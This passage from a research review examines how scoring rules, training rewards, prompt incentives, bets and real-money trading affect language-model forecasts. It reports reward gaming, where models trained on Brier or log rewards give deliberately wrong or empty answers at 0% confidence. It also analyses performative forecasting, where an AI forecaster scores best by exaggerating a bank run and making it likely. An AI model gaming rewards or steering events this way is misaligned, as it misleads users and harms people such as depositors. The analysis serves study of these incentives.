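Most of the smaller differences could be luck, because Turtel and colleagues trained only one model per reward for the main comparison. When they repeated the log and Brier runs with three random seeds each, the order on the Brier score reversed, with the log-trained models averaging 0.165 and the Brier-trained models 0.166. The log-trained models were still better calibrated on average, with an error of 0.043 against 0.066, although the worst log run (0.063) had a larger error than the best Brier run (0.059).

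#### Bias, information and noise

Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate how much changes in bias, information and noise each contributed to the improvement. Bias means that forecasts are too high or too low overall. Information is the part of the forecasts' variation that helps predict outcomes, and noise is the part that is unrelated to outcomes. The table gives each contribution as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score. A negative number means that training made that component worse.

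| Reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

The log and Brier rewards produced almost the same total improvement in different ways, and the difference was consistent across the three seeds. A log-trained model may suit someone who will act on a single forecast, because its answers vary less. The noise in a Brier-trained model matters less to someone who can ask several times. When Turtel and colleagues took the median of five answers, the Brier-trained model scored 0.161 and the log-trained model scored 0.163.

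For four of the five rewards, more than half of the gain came from reducing bias. The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the original model did, which suggests that the original tended to overestimate how likely events were.

#### Limits of the comparison

The Beta(8,8) model wrote about seven times as much as the spherical one, so the runs used different amounts of computation, and how long the models reasoned may explain some of the differences between rewards. Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software produced the questions, so they have a commercial interest in showing that this kind of training works.

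A bigger limitation is that the study used only proper rewards. Its only control was the untrained model, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the rewards being proper and how much came from training on outcomes at all.

An earlier experiment suggests that training on outcomes helps even when the reward is improper. Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, had Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, make two forecasts for each question, then trained it to prefer the one closer to the outcome, regardless of the margin. As with a GRPO group of two, this rewards exaggeration. Yet the Brier score on 2,300 Polymarket questions improved from 0.221 to 0.200. A control model trained on randomised preferences reached 0.214, so about a third of the gain didn't come from the outcomes. The forecasts did become more extreme. The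 share with a Brier score below 0.05 rose from 21% to 36%, and the share of bad misses, with a score above 0.5, rose from 7.3% to 8.9%. The study doesn't report calibration error, so it isn't clear whether the model became overconfident.

### A Brier term added to a reward for correct answers

Developers usually train reasoning models on mathematics or factual questions, and the usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It pays a lucky guess as well as a solid proof. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, compared it with a reward that also scores the model's confidence. The model gives an answer and then states the probability $r$ that the answer is correct. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

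$$R = c - (r - c)^2.$$

Here the forecaster controls the event it is forecasting, since it chooses the answer. Under a Brier reward alone, it could do well by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting 0%, as described earlier. Adding a bonus of 1 for a correct answer removes this incentive. A model that honestly reports a chance $p$ of being correct then expects a reward of $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and reporting its real chance. A bonus of 1 is the smallest that works, because with a bonus of $\lambda$ the slope of the expected reward is $\lambda - 1 + 2p$, which is negative when $\lambda$ is below 1 and $p$ is near 0.

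No bonus for correct answers is large enough to stop the log score from sometimes favoring deliberately wrong ones, because its penalties have no limit. With a bonus of 1, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns zero. Damani and colleagues tested this in a guessing game where the model could also give an invalid answer. The log-trained model learned to give the invalid answer almost every time and got nothing right, whereas the Brier-trained model guessed correctly 34% of the time. On ordinary questions the log-trained model did not collapse in this way, though it was slightly less accurate than the Brier-trained model. When the reward was the Brier term alone, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated.

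In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions whose answers require combining information from several paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

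| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other sets: accuracy | Six other sets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |

Adding the Brier term barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA. On the other datasets, training for correctness alone worsened calibration, while the combined reward halved the original error to 0.21, which is still large. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, the term reduced the error on mathematical problems from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy at about 73%. The benefit on HotpotQA was smaller for the newer Qwen3-8B, whose error fell from 0.36 to 0.23.

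The comparison slightly disadvantages the correctness-only model, which never had to state a confidence during training. But differences in instructions probably explain little of the gap. When Damani and colleagues told that model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term still had an error of 0.09 when they told it to skip the analysis.

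A reward for correctness alone ignores the stated probability, so it does not score that probability at all, even improperly. The experiment therefore shows that scoring a model's confidence improves that confidence, but not that a proper score works better than an improper one. The experiment also used answers that were already right or wrong when the model gave them, whereas forecasts of future events may involve chance that no amount of knowledge can remove.

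### Other forecasters trained on outcomes

Resolved questions are scarce, so several groups have looked for ways to get more training questions from the news. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generate questions automatically from daily news reports and train Qwen3 models on them. Xu and colleagues say the reward combines accuracy and the Brier score, much like the one Damani and colleagues use. The resulting model, OpenForecaster8B, matches much larger proprietary models, and training improved its accuracy, calibration and consistency.

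OpenForecaster learned from articles that a program had already selected. *AlphaBet*, published in October 2026, also trains the model to search for articles. At several dates before each event, the model searches, reads what it finds and makes a forecast, and each forecast gets its own Brier reward. This turned 1,028 Polymarket events into 3,965 training tasks. On 230 later events in the Forecast-Dojo test, training improved GLM-4.5-Air's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626, level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.624. These scores add up the squared errors over all the possible outcomes of a question, often more than two, so they are not comparable with those above. Giving every outcome the same probability would score 0.771. The trained model was still well behind the market, with an average log score 0.40 lower than the crowd's.

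Ye and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air with OpenForecaster's method. The trained model scored 0.765 on Forecast-Dojo, worse than the untrained model, but training improved its score on another test, FutureX, from 0.612 to 0.583. Ye and colleagues think it did worse on Forecast-Dojo because it gathered less evidence. It made 8.3 searches and other tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model.

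To see what their training had improved, Ye and colleagues gave different models the same sets of articles. Every model's Brier score was 0.011 to 0.016 better with articles found by the trained model than with articles found by the untrained one. Training improved forecasting more than it improved search. With identical articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06. It was still 0.035 better with no articles at all, so more than half of this gain did not depend on reading the evidence better.

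### Recalibrating an untrained model instead

If training mostly corrects a model's habits with numbers, there may be a cheaper way to do it. A developer can leave the model alone, collect its forecasts for questions that have since resolved, and learn how to adjust them. A common method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers $a$ and $b$ so that

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b,$$

where $p$ is the model's forecast and $p'$ the corrected one. The number $a$ corrects overconfidence or timidity, and $b$ corrects a general lean towards yes or no. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0$, for example, a forecast of 90% becomes 75% and one of 80% becomes 67%.

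Turtel and colleagues did not try this, but their figures allow a rough estimate of its effect. The untrained model's calibration error of 0.110 is the average of the gaps in ten bins. Shifting every forecast in a bin by that bin's gap would lower the bin's Brier score by the square of the gap. The average of the squared gaps is at least the square of the average gap, 0.110² = 0.012, so the overall score would fall from 0.186 to 0.174 or lower. That is more than half of the improvement from training, which lowered the score to 0.165. This estimate is somewhat generous because it uses the test outcomes to choose the shifts, but it suggests that a large part of the improvement did not require retraining a model with 120 billion parameters.

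Taking the median of five answers from the untrained model also helps, and requires no training or record of past forecasts. It lowered the Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179 but left the calibration error almost unchanged at 0.107.

A simple correction such as Platt scaling with a positive $a$ cannot make a model better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, because it keeps all forecasts in the same order and so leaves the ranking score unchanged. Training raised this score modestly, from 0.725 to between 0.735 and 0.751. The case for training is stronger when the model also learns to search, as in *AlphaBet*, because adjusting the final number cannot make up for an article the model didn't find.

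Damani and colleagues tested an alternative of this kind, training a second 7-billion-parameter model to read the correctness-only model's answers and estimate the chance that each was right. On HotpotQA and the six other datasets, it performed nearly as well as the combined reward. On mathematics the two had the same calibration error, 0.10, and the separate model had the better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.17. Its main disadvantage is that it requires running two large models.

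A much smaller corrector may be enough for forecasting. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* presents one built on a one-billion-parameter model, which reads the question and another model's forecast and returns a revised probability. It was trained on 7,824 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket and tested on 1,614 later ones. It generally gave better calibrated and more accurate forecasts than models fine-tuned for forecasting, and it improved those models' forecasts too. Since it needs only a forecast from the other model, it also works with models whose weights are secret.

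The small model that corrects the forecaster's numbers does more than simple recalibration. It reads the question, so it can learn that some kinds of event rarely happen, and it learns from human forecasts as well as from outcomes. Its training still uses a proper score, because the part that uses outcomes minimises the negative log score. The stake has moved from the forecaster to this small model, which may affect whether the forecaster has a reason to influence events.

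Ye and colleagues also report results for BLF, a method that combines repeated searching with recalibration, without changing the model's weights. On the same base model, GLM-4.5-Air, BLF lowered the Forecast-Dojo score from 0.731 to 0.671, a little over half of the improvement from *AlphaBet*'s training. On FutureX, BLF achieved only about a quarter of the improvement from training.

None of these comparisons uses the same model, questions and amount of compute for both methods. Xu and colleagues call for an experiment that does, because researchers may otherwise credit training with removing a distortion that a simple calibrator could have fixed.

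## Tips, bets and money offered at the time of asking

Most people who want a forecast from a language model can't retrain it. They can only create stakes by telling it in the prompt that something depends on the answer, asking it to bet, or betting real money on its predictions.

### Stakes described in a forecasting prompt

The most direct test of how such wording affects forecasts is in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench to four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. They compared a plain control prompt that asked for a probability with 37 prompts that changed or added an instruction. Four of the 37 concerned scoring, money or the importance of the answer.

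| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Average distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Control | | 13.4 points |
| A tip of up to $100 | +0.006 | 16.0 points |
| A statement that the Brier score will measure accuracy | +0.006 | 14.8 points |
| A plea that the forecast matters personally and professionally | +0.004 | 14.2 points |
| "This is very important to my career" | +0.004 | 13.4 points |

All four changes are slightly for the worse, but none is statistically significant. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the tip's effect of about −0.004 to +0.016, where positive values are worse. A benefit close to the 0.02 that Turtel and colleagues got from training is therefore very unlikely, at least for these models.

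The tip was a badly designed stake, though. It paid $100 for a forecast of 0% or 100% and $2 less for each percentage point towards 50%. Read literally, this rule makes the payment independent of the outcome. Even if a model assumed that a forecast on the wrong side earns nothing, its best answer would still be 0% or 100%, as under the linear score. The models' forecasts moved only slightly towards the higher payments. Their control forecasts would have earned an average of $26.80 under this rule, compared with $32 for their forecasts with the tip on offer. Even this small shift may not have been caused by the tip, because 34 of the 37 prompts moved forecasts away from 50%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning moved them further, to an average of 17.2 points from 50%, compared with 16 points with the tip.

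The prompt about the Brier score mentions a proper scoring rule but offers no reward for a good score. The theory is about payments that follow a proper scoring rule, and none of the prompts offered one.

### Tips and threats on other tasks

Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, has said that models tend to do better if you threaten them. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, using 198 doctoral-level science questions and 100 engineering questions. They added tips of a thousand or a trillion dollars, threats to punch the model or kick a puppy, and four other appeals to the prompt. Five models, including GPT-4o and o4-mini, answered every question 25 times with each prompt. Accuracy differed significantly from the plain prompt in only 5 of 40 comparisons on the science questions and 10 of 40 on the engineering questions, and some of these differences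 were losses. An email threatening to shut the model down led two Gemini models to discuss the email instead of answering the question.

Accuracy on individual questions changed by up to 36 percentage points between prompts. Meincke and colleagues take this as a sign that prompts have real but unpredictable effects, but chance could explain much of the variation. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 25 answers will differ by 28 points or more about one time in fifteen, and the study made thousands of such comparisons.

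Newer models don't seem to respond to money either. In the 23-model study described earlier, Belotti and colleagues offered $0.50 per correct answer. Average accuracy was 68.6% with the offer and 68.1% when the prompt ruled out payment. Telling the models to act as human participants made no difference. Belotti and colleagues explain that a model has no effort to adjust, since each query triggers a fixed computation. This is too strong for models that can vary how long they reason before answering. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the small model Mistral 7B wrote an average of 452 tokens with no incentive, 440 when offered money and 470 when threatened with losing it. But the offer slightly lowered its performance score, from 5.11 to 5.01, and the threat didn't raise it. Belotti and colleagues also capped each response at 2,048 tokens, including the reasoning, which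 limited how much longer their models could reason.

Incentive wording has a clearer effect on whether a model answers at all. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) asked models to label people's occupations and other traits from a text, with "cannot determine" as the right label when the text gave no evidence. The models supplied an unsupported occupation in 17.0% of cases without any incentive, 29.3% when the prompt offered money for a definite label, and 25.7% when it threatened to remove annotators for low accuracy. GPT-5.6 Luna's abstention rate fell from 67.7% to 49.8% under the threat, even though the threat should have made the models more careful. Adding a stake to make a model more cautious may therefore make it less so.

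Asking for caution directly may work better. *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) gave the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B the same arithmetic problems with two kinds of prompt. One praised hedging when unsure, and the other praised confident, concise answers. The model made 4 confident errors when hedging was praised and 8 when confidence was praised. At the higher reasoning setting, it answered correctly in 19 of 24 runs with the hedging prompt and 16 of 24 with the confidence prompt, a difference of only three answers. At the medium setting, accuracy was the same with both.

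### What an even-odds bet reveals

A bet could be more informative than a promise, because the model has to choose how much to risk. Suppose a bettor thinks a claim has a probability $p$ of being true. It stakes $s$ coins at even odds, so it wins $s$ coins if the claim is true and loses $s$ if it is false. Its expected profit is

$$ps - (1-p)s = s(2p-1).$$

If $p$ is above one half, every extra coin staked adds to the expected profit. A bettor who cares only about average winnings therefore stakes the maximum whether it is 51% or 99% sure, so its stake shows only which side it favours.

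The stake says more if the bettor maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth, a policy known as the Kelly rule after a 1956 paper by John Kelly. Suppose it stakes a fraction $f$ of its wealth. The expected change in log wealth is

$$p\ln(1+f) + (1-p)\ln(1-f).$$

The slope, $p/(1+f) - (1-p)/(1-f)$, is zero at $f = 2p-1$. A Kelly bettor therefore stakes 10% of its wealth if it is 55% sure, 50% if 75% sure, and 90% if 95% sure. An observer can recover the probability from the stake using $p = (1+f)/2$.

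Choosing a Kelly stake is equivalent to reporting a probability under the log score. Let $r$ be the probability that the stake implies, so that $f = 2r-1$. Log wealth changes by $\ln(2r)$ after a win and by $\ln(2(1-r))$ after a loss. These are the log scores for a forecast of $r$, plus the constant $\ln 2$. The Kelly stake therefore reveals the bettor's real probability for the same reason that reporting one's real probability maximizes the expected log score.

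#### The LLMCoin pilot

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) tested even-odds betting with an invented currency. Six models first answered 100 mathematics and logic questions. Three others (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking) then predicted whether each answer was correct, in four rounds of 25 questions, and saw the results after every round. In the control runs they said only yes or no. In the betting runs they also started with one million LLMCoin, staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction, and were told to maximise their final balance. Each condition produced 5,400 predictions.

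Accuracy was 81.5% in the betting runs and 79.1% in the control runs, a difference that could be due to chance ($p = .089$). The size of the stakes was more informative than this difference.

| Stake in LLMCoin | Bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

The models placed far fewer large bets than a pure profit-maximiser would have. A profit-maximiser would bet the maximum of 100,000 on each of its surest predictions in every round until its balance ran out. With the balances these models reached, it would have placed about 850 maximum bets over the nine runs. The models placed only 170 bets of 40,000 or more, and 168 of those were correct.

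The stakes can't be read as Kelly stakes either. The smallest ones, at most 1,000 coins or 0.1% of the starting balance, won 74% of the time. A Kelly bettor who was 74% sure of a single bet would stake 48% of its balance on it, though it would have to stake less here because 150 bets in each round shared one balance. So the stakes rank the predictions by certainty, but they don't give probabilities whose calibration one could check.

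Part of the pattern in the table may come from pooling the rounds. The average balance grew from 1.0 million to 4.3 million by the start of the last round, which allowed larger bets. Accuracy rose over the same period, from 75.3% to 87.2%. Later bets would therefore be larger and more often right even if bet size were unrelated to accuracy within each round. Pooling can't explain the whole pattern, because the largest bets were right far more often than the last round's average.

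Todasco also found that accuracy improved more between the first and last rounds in the betting runs (by 12.0 percentage points) than in the control runs (2.9), but the betting runs started 4 points lower. There was also a simple pattern to discover, since four of the six models answered at least 90% of the questions correctly and the other two at most 38%. Always predicting success for those four and failure for the other two would have been right 86.2% of the time, which is higher than the overall accuracy in either the betting or the control runs.

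The pilot's main weakness is that Todasco never asked the control models how confident they were, so their answers couldn't reveal any difference in confidence. A third group that stated a probability for each prediction, without coins, might have provided the same information or better. The pilot shows that stakes can carry information about confidence, but the gain may come from asking for a number rather than from having something to lose.

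#### Wagers with a rising cost

The all-or-nothing problem also affects schemes in which several forecasters bet against each other. In a standard version, each participant receives its wager times the difference between its own score and the group's wager-weighted average. A participant that expects to beat the average should wager as much as it can, and one that doesn't should wager nothing. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, change the payment to

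$$w\,(S - B - cw),$$

where $w$ is the wager, $S$ is the participant's own proper score, $B$ is a baseline that depends only on the other participants, and $c$ is a positive constant. A participant that expects to beat the baseline by $a$ now expects $wa - cw^2$, which is highest at $w = a/(2c)$. The best wager is proportional to the expected advantage. Because the participant's forecast has no effect on $B$, it should also report its real probability, whatever the others do.

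The same charge would also fix the even-odds bet. There the expected advantage per coin is $2p-1$, so with $c = 1/2$ the best stake is $2p-1$, the same as under the Kelly rule. If the stake implies a probability $r$, the bettor ends up with $\tfrac12 - 2(1-r)^2$ after a win and $\tfrac12 - 2r^2$ after a loss. This is the negative Brier score, doubled and shifted by a constant, so the bet that gets an honest probability from a profit-maximiser is a proper scoring rule.

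Luo and colleagues trained small networks to set each model's wager from its internal activations, rather than asking the model to choose a wager in words. They then used the wagers as weights when averaging the models' predictions. On four question-answering tests and one forecasting test, the averages were about as good as those of methods that need central access to every model. The wagers don't measure confidence as such, because a model that is certain of something the others also know has no advantage and should wager nothing. The payments were a reward for the networks in training, so the result doesn't show how a model responds when a prompt offers it a bet.

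### Stated penalties for wrong answers

A prompt can also state a penalty for being wrong and let the model decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess partly because the usual tests reward guessing: a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank. The remedy is to make mistakes cost something. Under the rule in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a correct answer earns $1-t$, a wrong one loses $t$, and abstaining earns zero. A model whose answer has a probability $p$ of being correct expects

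$$p(1-t) - (1-p)t = p - t,$$

so it should answer only if $p$ is above $t$. With $t$ at 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake costs 0.85. A model that followed this rule would gradually reveal its confidence as the threshold rose, because it would stop answering once $t$ passed its probability of being right.

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested whether small open models behave this way, using 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 500 factual questions. One prompt gave only the scoring rule. Another added a line telling the model to reply with its answer or "I abstain". For comparison, Moon also decided outside the model whether to keep each answer, by estimating the chance that it was right, recalibrating that estimate and keeping the answer only if the recalibrated estimate passed the threshold.

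| Share of questions not answered | $t$ = 0.5 | $t$ = 0.75 | $t$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule alone | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Scoring rule and "I abstain" line | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Threshold applied outside the model | 54% | 83% | 96% |

The extra line had a far larger effect than the size of the penalty, which made almost no difference. With the rule alone, the models even answered slightly more often as the penalty for mistakes rose. The jump to 91% came mostly from giving the models the option not to answer, so it doesn't show that they understood the stakes.

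To test whether the models failed because they didn't know how likely they were to be right, Moon showed them their own answer, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, they averaged 0.037. They averaged 0.18 when the prompt contained the numbers but no question. Qwen3-14B, a larger model, scored 0.46 even with the question present. But when it had to judge its own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its abstention rate by only 3.4 percentage points.

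Larger models respond more, but still not well. According to Moon, four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, yet at 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than if they had never answered. Moon also cites a test in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions although the stated threshold was only 10%. Models do have some information about their own reliability. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured models' confidence on 1,000 questions, then let them abstain on the same questions, and argues that confidence helps cause the decision to abstain or answer. But models seem not to compare that confidence with the stated penalty.

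A user for whom mistakes have real consequences may therefore do better to get a probability from the model and apply the threshold afterwards. At $t$ = 0.5, this clearly beat the "I abstain" prompt for all 12 of Moon's models. However, Moon recalibrated the probabilities using correct answers from the same set of questions, which makes the method look better than it is. When Moon fitted the recalibration on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the method sometimes did worse than the simple prompt. Training is not an easy fix either. A model that Moon trained on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more.

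### Models that trade with real money

In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, the best 2026 evidence on real stakes, Gu, Kagan and colleagues gave Gemini 3 a Kalshi account with $200 for 26 days in April and May. Every two hours the system made forecasts for the eligible markets, and a formula turned them into trades. It traded in 129 markets and ended with $360.67, a gain of 80%. A handful of trades accounted for much of the gain, which was 24% without the three best and three worst. One of the five authors works for Kalshi, which benefits if people believe good forecasters can make money there.

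This experiment measures profit, and a profit doesn't imply that the forecasts were calibrated. Suppose the market's price for a one-dollar contract is $m$. Under the betting formula for the Brier score, a forecaster who believes $p$ buys $2(p-m)$ contracts, or bets against the event if this is negative. If $y$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the profit before trading costs is

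$$2(p-m)(y-m) = \bigl[(m-y)^2 - (p-y)^2\bigr] + (p-m)^2.$$

The term in square brackets is the amount by which the forecast's Brier score beats the market's. The last term depends only on how far the forecaster disagrees with the market, and it is never negative. A bad forecaster can therefore make money. If an event has a true chance of 60%, the market price is 50 cents and the forecast is 90%, the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.33, worse than the market's 0.25. But the disagreement term is 0.16, which leaves an expected profit of 8 cents. The forecaster profits because the true chance and the forecast are both above the market price, even though events it rates at 90% would happen only 60% of the time.

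Gu and colleagues found the same thing in simulated trades based on 94,453 forecasts by 18 models. The table breaks down the returns of some of the best performers as percentages of the money spent.

| Model | From better scores than the market | From disagreement | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7 |
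| GPT-5.5 | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 |

GPT-5.5 made a profit even though its scores were worse than the market's. The simulation assumes the trades don't move prices, so real returns would be lower. In the live test with Gemini 3, the same kind of breakdown attributes 72 of the 80 percentage points to better scores, but it gives most weight to the few trades with the largest gains or losses.

Conversely, good forecasts can lose money because of how the forecaster bets. In simulated trading with the Kelly rule, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 lost essentially everything they staked. The rule treats the forecast as the true probability, so an overconfident forecast leads to an oversized bet. A trading balance, whether high or low, is therefore a poor measure of calibration.

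Studies that measure calibration and profit separately confirm that better calibration does not always bring higher profit. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) ranked 23 models by Brier score, calibration error and simulated returns, and got three different orders. The models it examined were better calibrated than the market, yet most struggled to make money against it. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) found that four frontier agents made similar predictions and that none beat the bookmaker, but that they differed sharply in calibration and betting discipline.

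None of these trading studies compares the same model's forecasts with and without money at risk, so they can't show that money improves the forecasts. In the Kalshi test, the money probably didn't affect the forecasts, because the model supplied probabilities and a formula set the size of the bets. The money did give the account's owner a financial interest in the outcome of each event, which would matter much more if the system placing the bets could also affect the event.

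## Forecasts that change the event they are about

The theory of proper scoring rules assumes that the forecaster can't affect the event. McCarthy stated this condition explicitly in 1956, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), and most later work assumes it. But publishing a forecast can itself affect the event. If a trusted service announces that a bank will probably fail, depositors may withdraw their money, which makes the failure more likely. A forecast whose publication changes the probability of its event is called *performative*.

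### An old argument about public predictions

Economists and sociologists wrote about such forecasts long before language models existed. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the subject, begins with Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast published with authority would change the economic activity it described. Twenty years later, the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that makes people act in ways that turn it true. He illustrated it with an invented bank run, as *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) notes.

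In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, argued that a public prediction can be correct even if it changes the event it is about. Their argument uses what is now called a reaction function, $f$, where $f(p)$ is the event's true probability after the forecaster announces $p$. Suppose that a candidate's supporters stay at home when victory looks safe, so that $f(p) = 0.9 - 0.5p$. Announcing an 80% chance of victory makes the true chance 50%, and announcing 40% makes it 70%. But announcing 60% makes it 60%, so that forecast is correct. A forecast for which $f(p) = p$ is called a *fixed point*.

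By Simon's argument, a fixed point exists whenever $f$ is continuous. The graph of $f$ is a curve in a square, with the announced probability along the bottom and the true probability up the side. Correct forecasts lie on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The curve starts on or above the diagonal, because no probability is below 0, and ends on or below it, because none is above 1. A curve without jumps must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere.

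However, real reactions may change abruptly as the forecast changes. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites a later critic, Henshel, who thought that continuous reaction functions rarely describe societies. Suppose a government prevents a disaster if the forecast is 50% or more, but otherwise does nothing and the disaster is certain to happen. Then every forecast is wrong. Even where a correct forecast exists, the 1954 argument doesn't show that a forecaster with a stake would choose it.

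### The honest forecast and the best-scoring one

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which brought the problem into machine learning, defines two goals. A forecast is *performatively stable* if, on the outcomes that follow from announcing it, no other forecast would have a better expected score. With a strictly proper scoring rule and a single event, the stable forecasts are the fixed points. The *performative optimum* is the forecast with the best expected score when its own effect on the event is included.

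Their example is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With suitable numbers, its reaction function is $f(p) = 0.6 + 0.2p$, so every 10 percentage points added to the forecast add 2 points to the true chance. The only fixed point is 75%, with an expected Brier score of 0.1875. The performative optimum is 83.3%. This forecast overstates the true chance, which becomes 76.7%, but it lowers the expected Brier score to 0.1833 because it makes the event slightly easier to predict.

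When a forecast is self-defeating, the forecaster gains by shifting it the other way. In the election example, the best report under the Brier score is 57.5%, which makes the candidate's true chance of winning 61.25%. Understating the candidate's chances brings a few more supporters to the polls and makes the result a little more certain.

### A bank run with three honest forecasts

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast when deciding whether to withdraw their money. The reaction function is

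$$f(p) = p - 1.5\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

The last term is zero when $p$ is 10%, 60% or 90%, so these are the fixed points. If the newspaper announces 10%, most depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 10%. If it announces 90%, enough of them panic to make the chance 90%. The table compares these forecasts with three inaccurate ones.

| Announced chance of a run | True chance after the announcement | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
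|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 | −0.316 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 | −0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 | −0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 | −0.325 |
| 97% | 93.6% | 0.061 | **−0.252** |
| 100% | 94.6% | **0.054** | −∞ |

Under the Brier score, the forecaster does best by reporting that a run is certain. The run then has a 94.6% chance of happening, and the expected score of 0.054 is better than any honest forecast can achieve. Under the log score, reporting 100% risks an infinite penalty, so the best report is about 97%, which makes the true chance about 94%. The forecaster still exaggerates, but by 3.5 points instead of 5.4. Under both scores, it does best by making a run very likely, although it could have honestly forecast 10% and left the bank fairly safe.

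Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to improve a score. *Learning* means fitting the world as it is, and *steering* means moving the world to a state that is easier to predict. Suppose the forecaster switches from the honest 90% to 100%. If the chance of a run stayed at 90%, the forecaster's expected Brier score would worsen from 0.090 to 0.100, a loss of 0.010 from learning less well. But the announcement also raises the chance of a run to 94.6%, which improves the score to 0.054, a gain of 0.046 from steering.

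There are two separate faults here, and they match the two terms of the expected Brier score given earlier, with $f(p)$ as the event's probability:

$$\bigl(p-f(p)\bigr)^2 + f(p)\bigl(1-f(p)\bigr).$$

The first term is the penalty for an inaccurate report. It is only 0.003 for the announcement of certain failure, even though that announcement misleads any depositor who believes it. The second term makes up the remaining 0.051. It depends on how unpredictable the event is, and it gives the forecaster a preference about what happens to the bank.

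A forecaster that could only give honest answers would still have this preference. It would avoid the 60% forecast because a run with a 60% chance is hard to predict. It would be indifferent between announcing 10% and 90%, since both score 0.090, even though the difference would matter to the depositors.

### Why honesty almost never scores best

A different scoring rule might seem to be the answer, but Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule has the problem. The reason is visible in the convex curve $G$ introduced earlier, which gives an honest forecaster's expected reward at each probability. A forecaster that announces $p$ now expects

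$$G(p) + G'(p)\bigl(f(p)-p\bigr).$$

The slope of this reward with respect to the report is

$$G''(p)\bigl(f(p)-p\bigr) + G'(p)\,f'(p).$$

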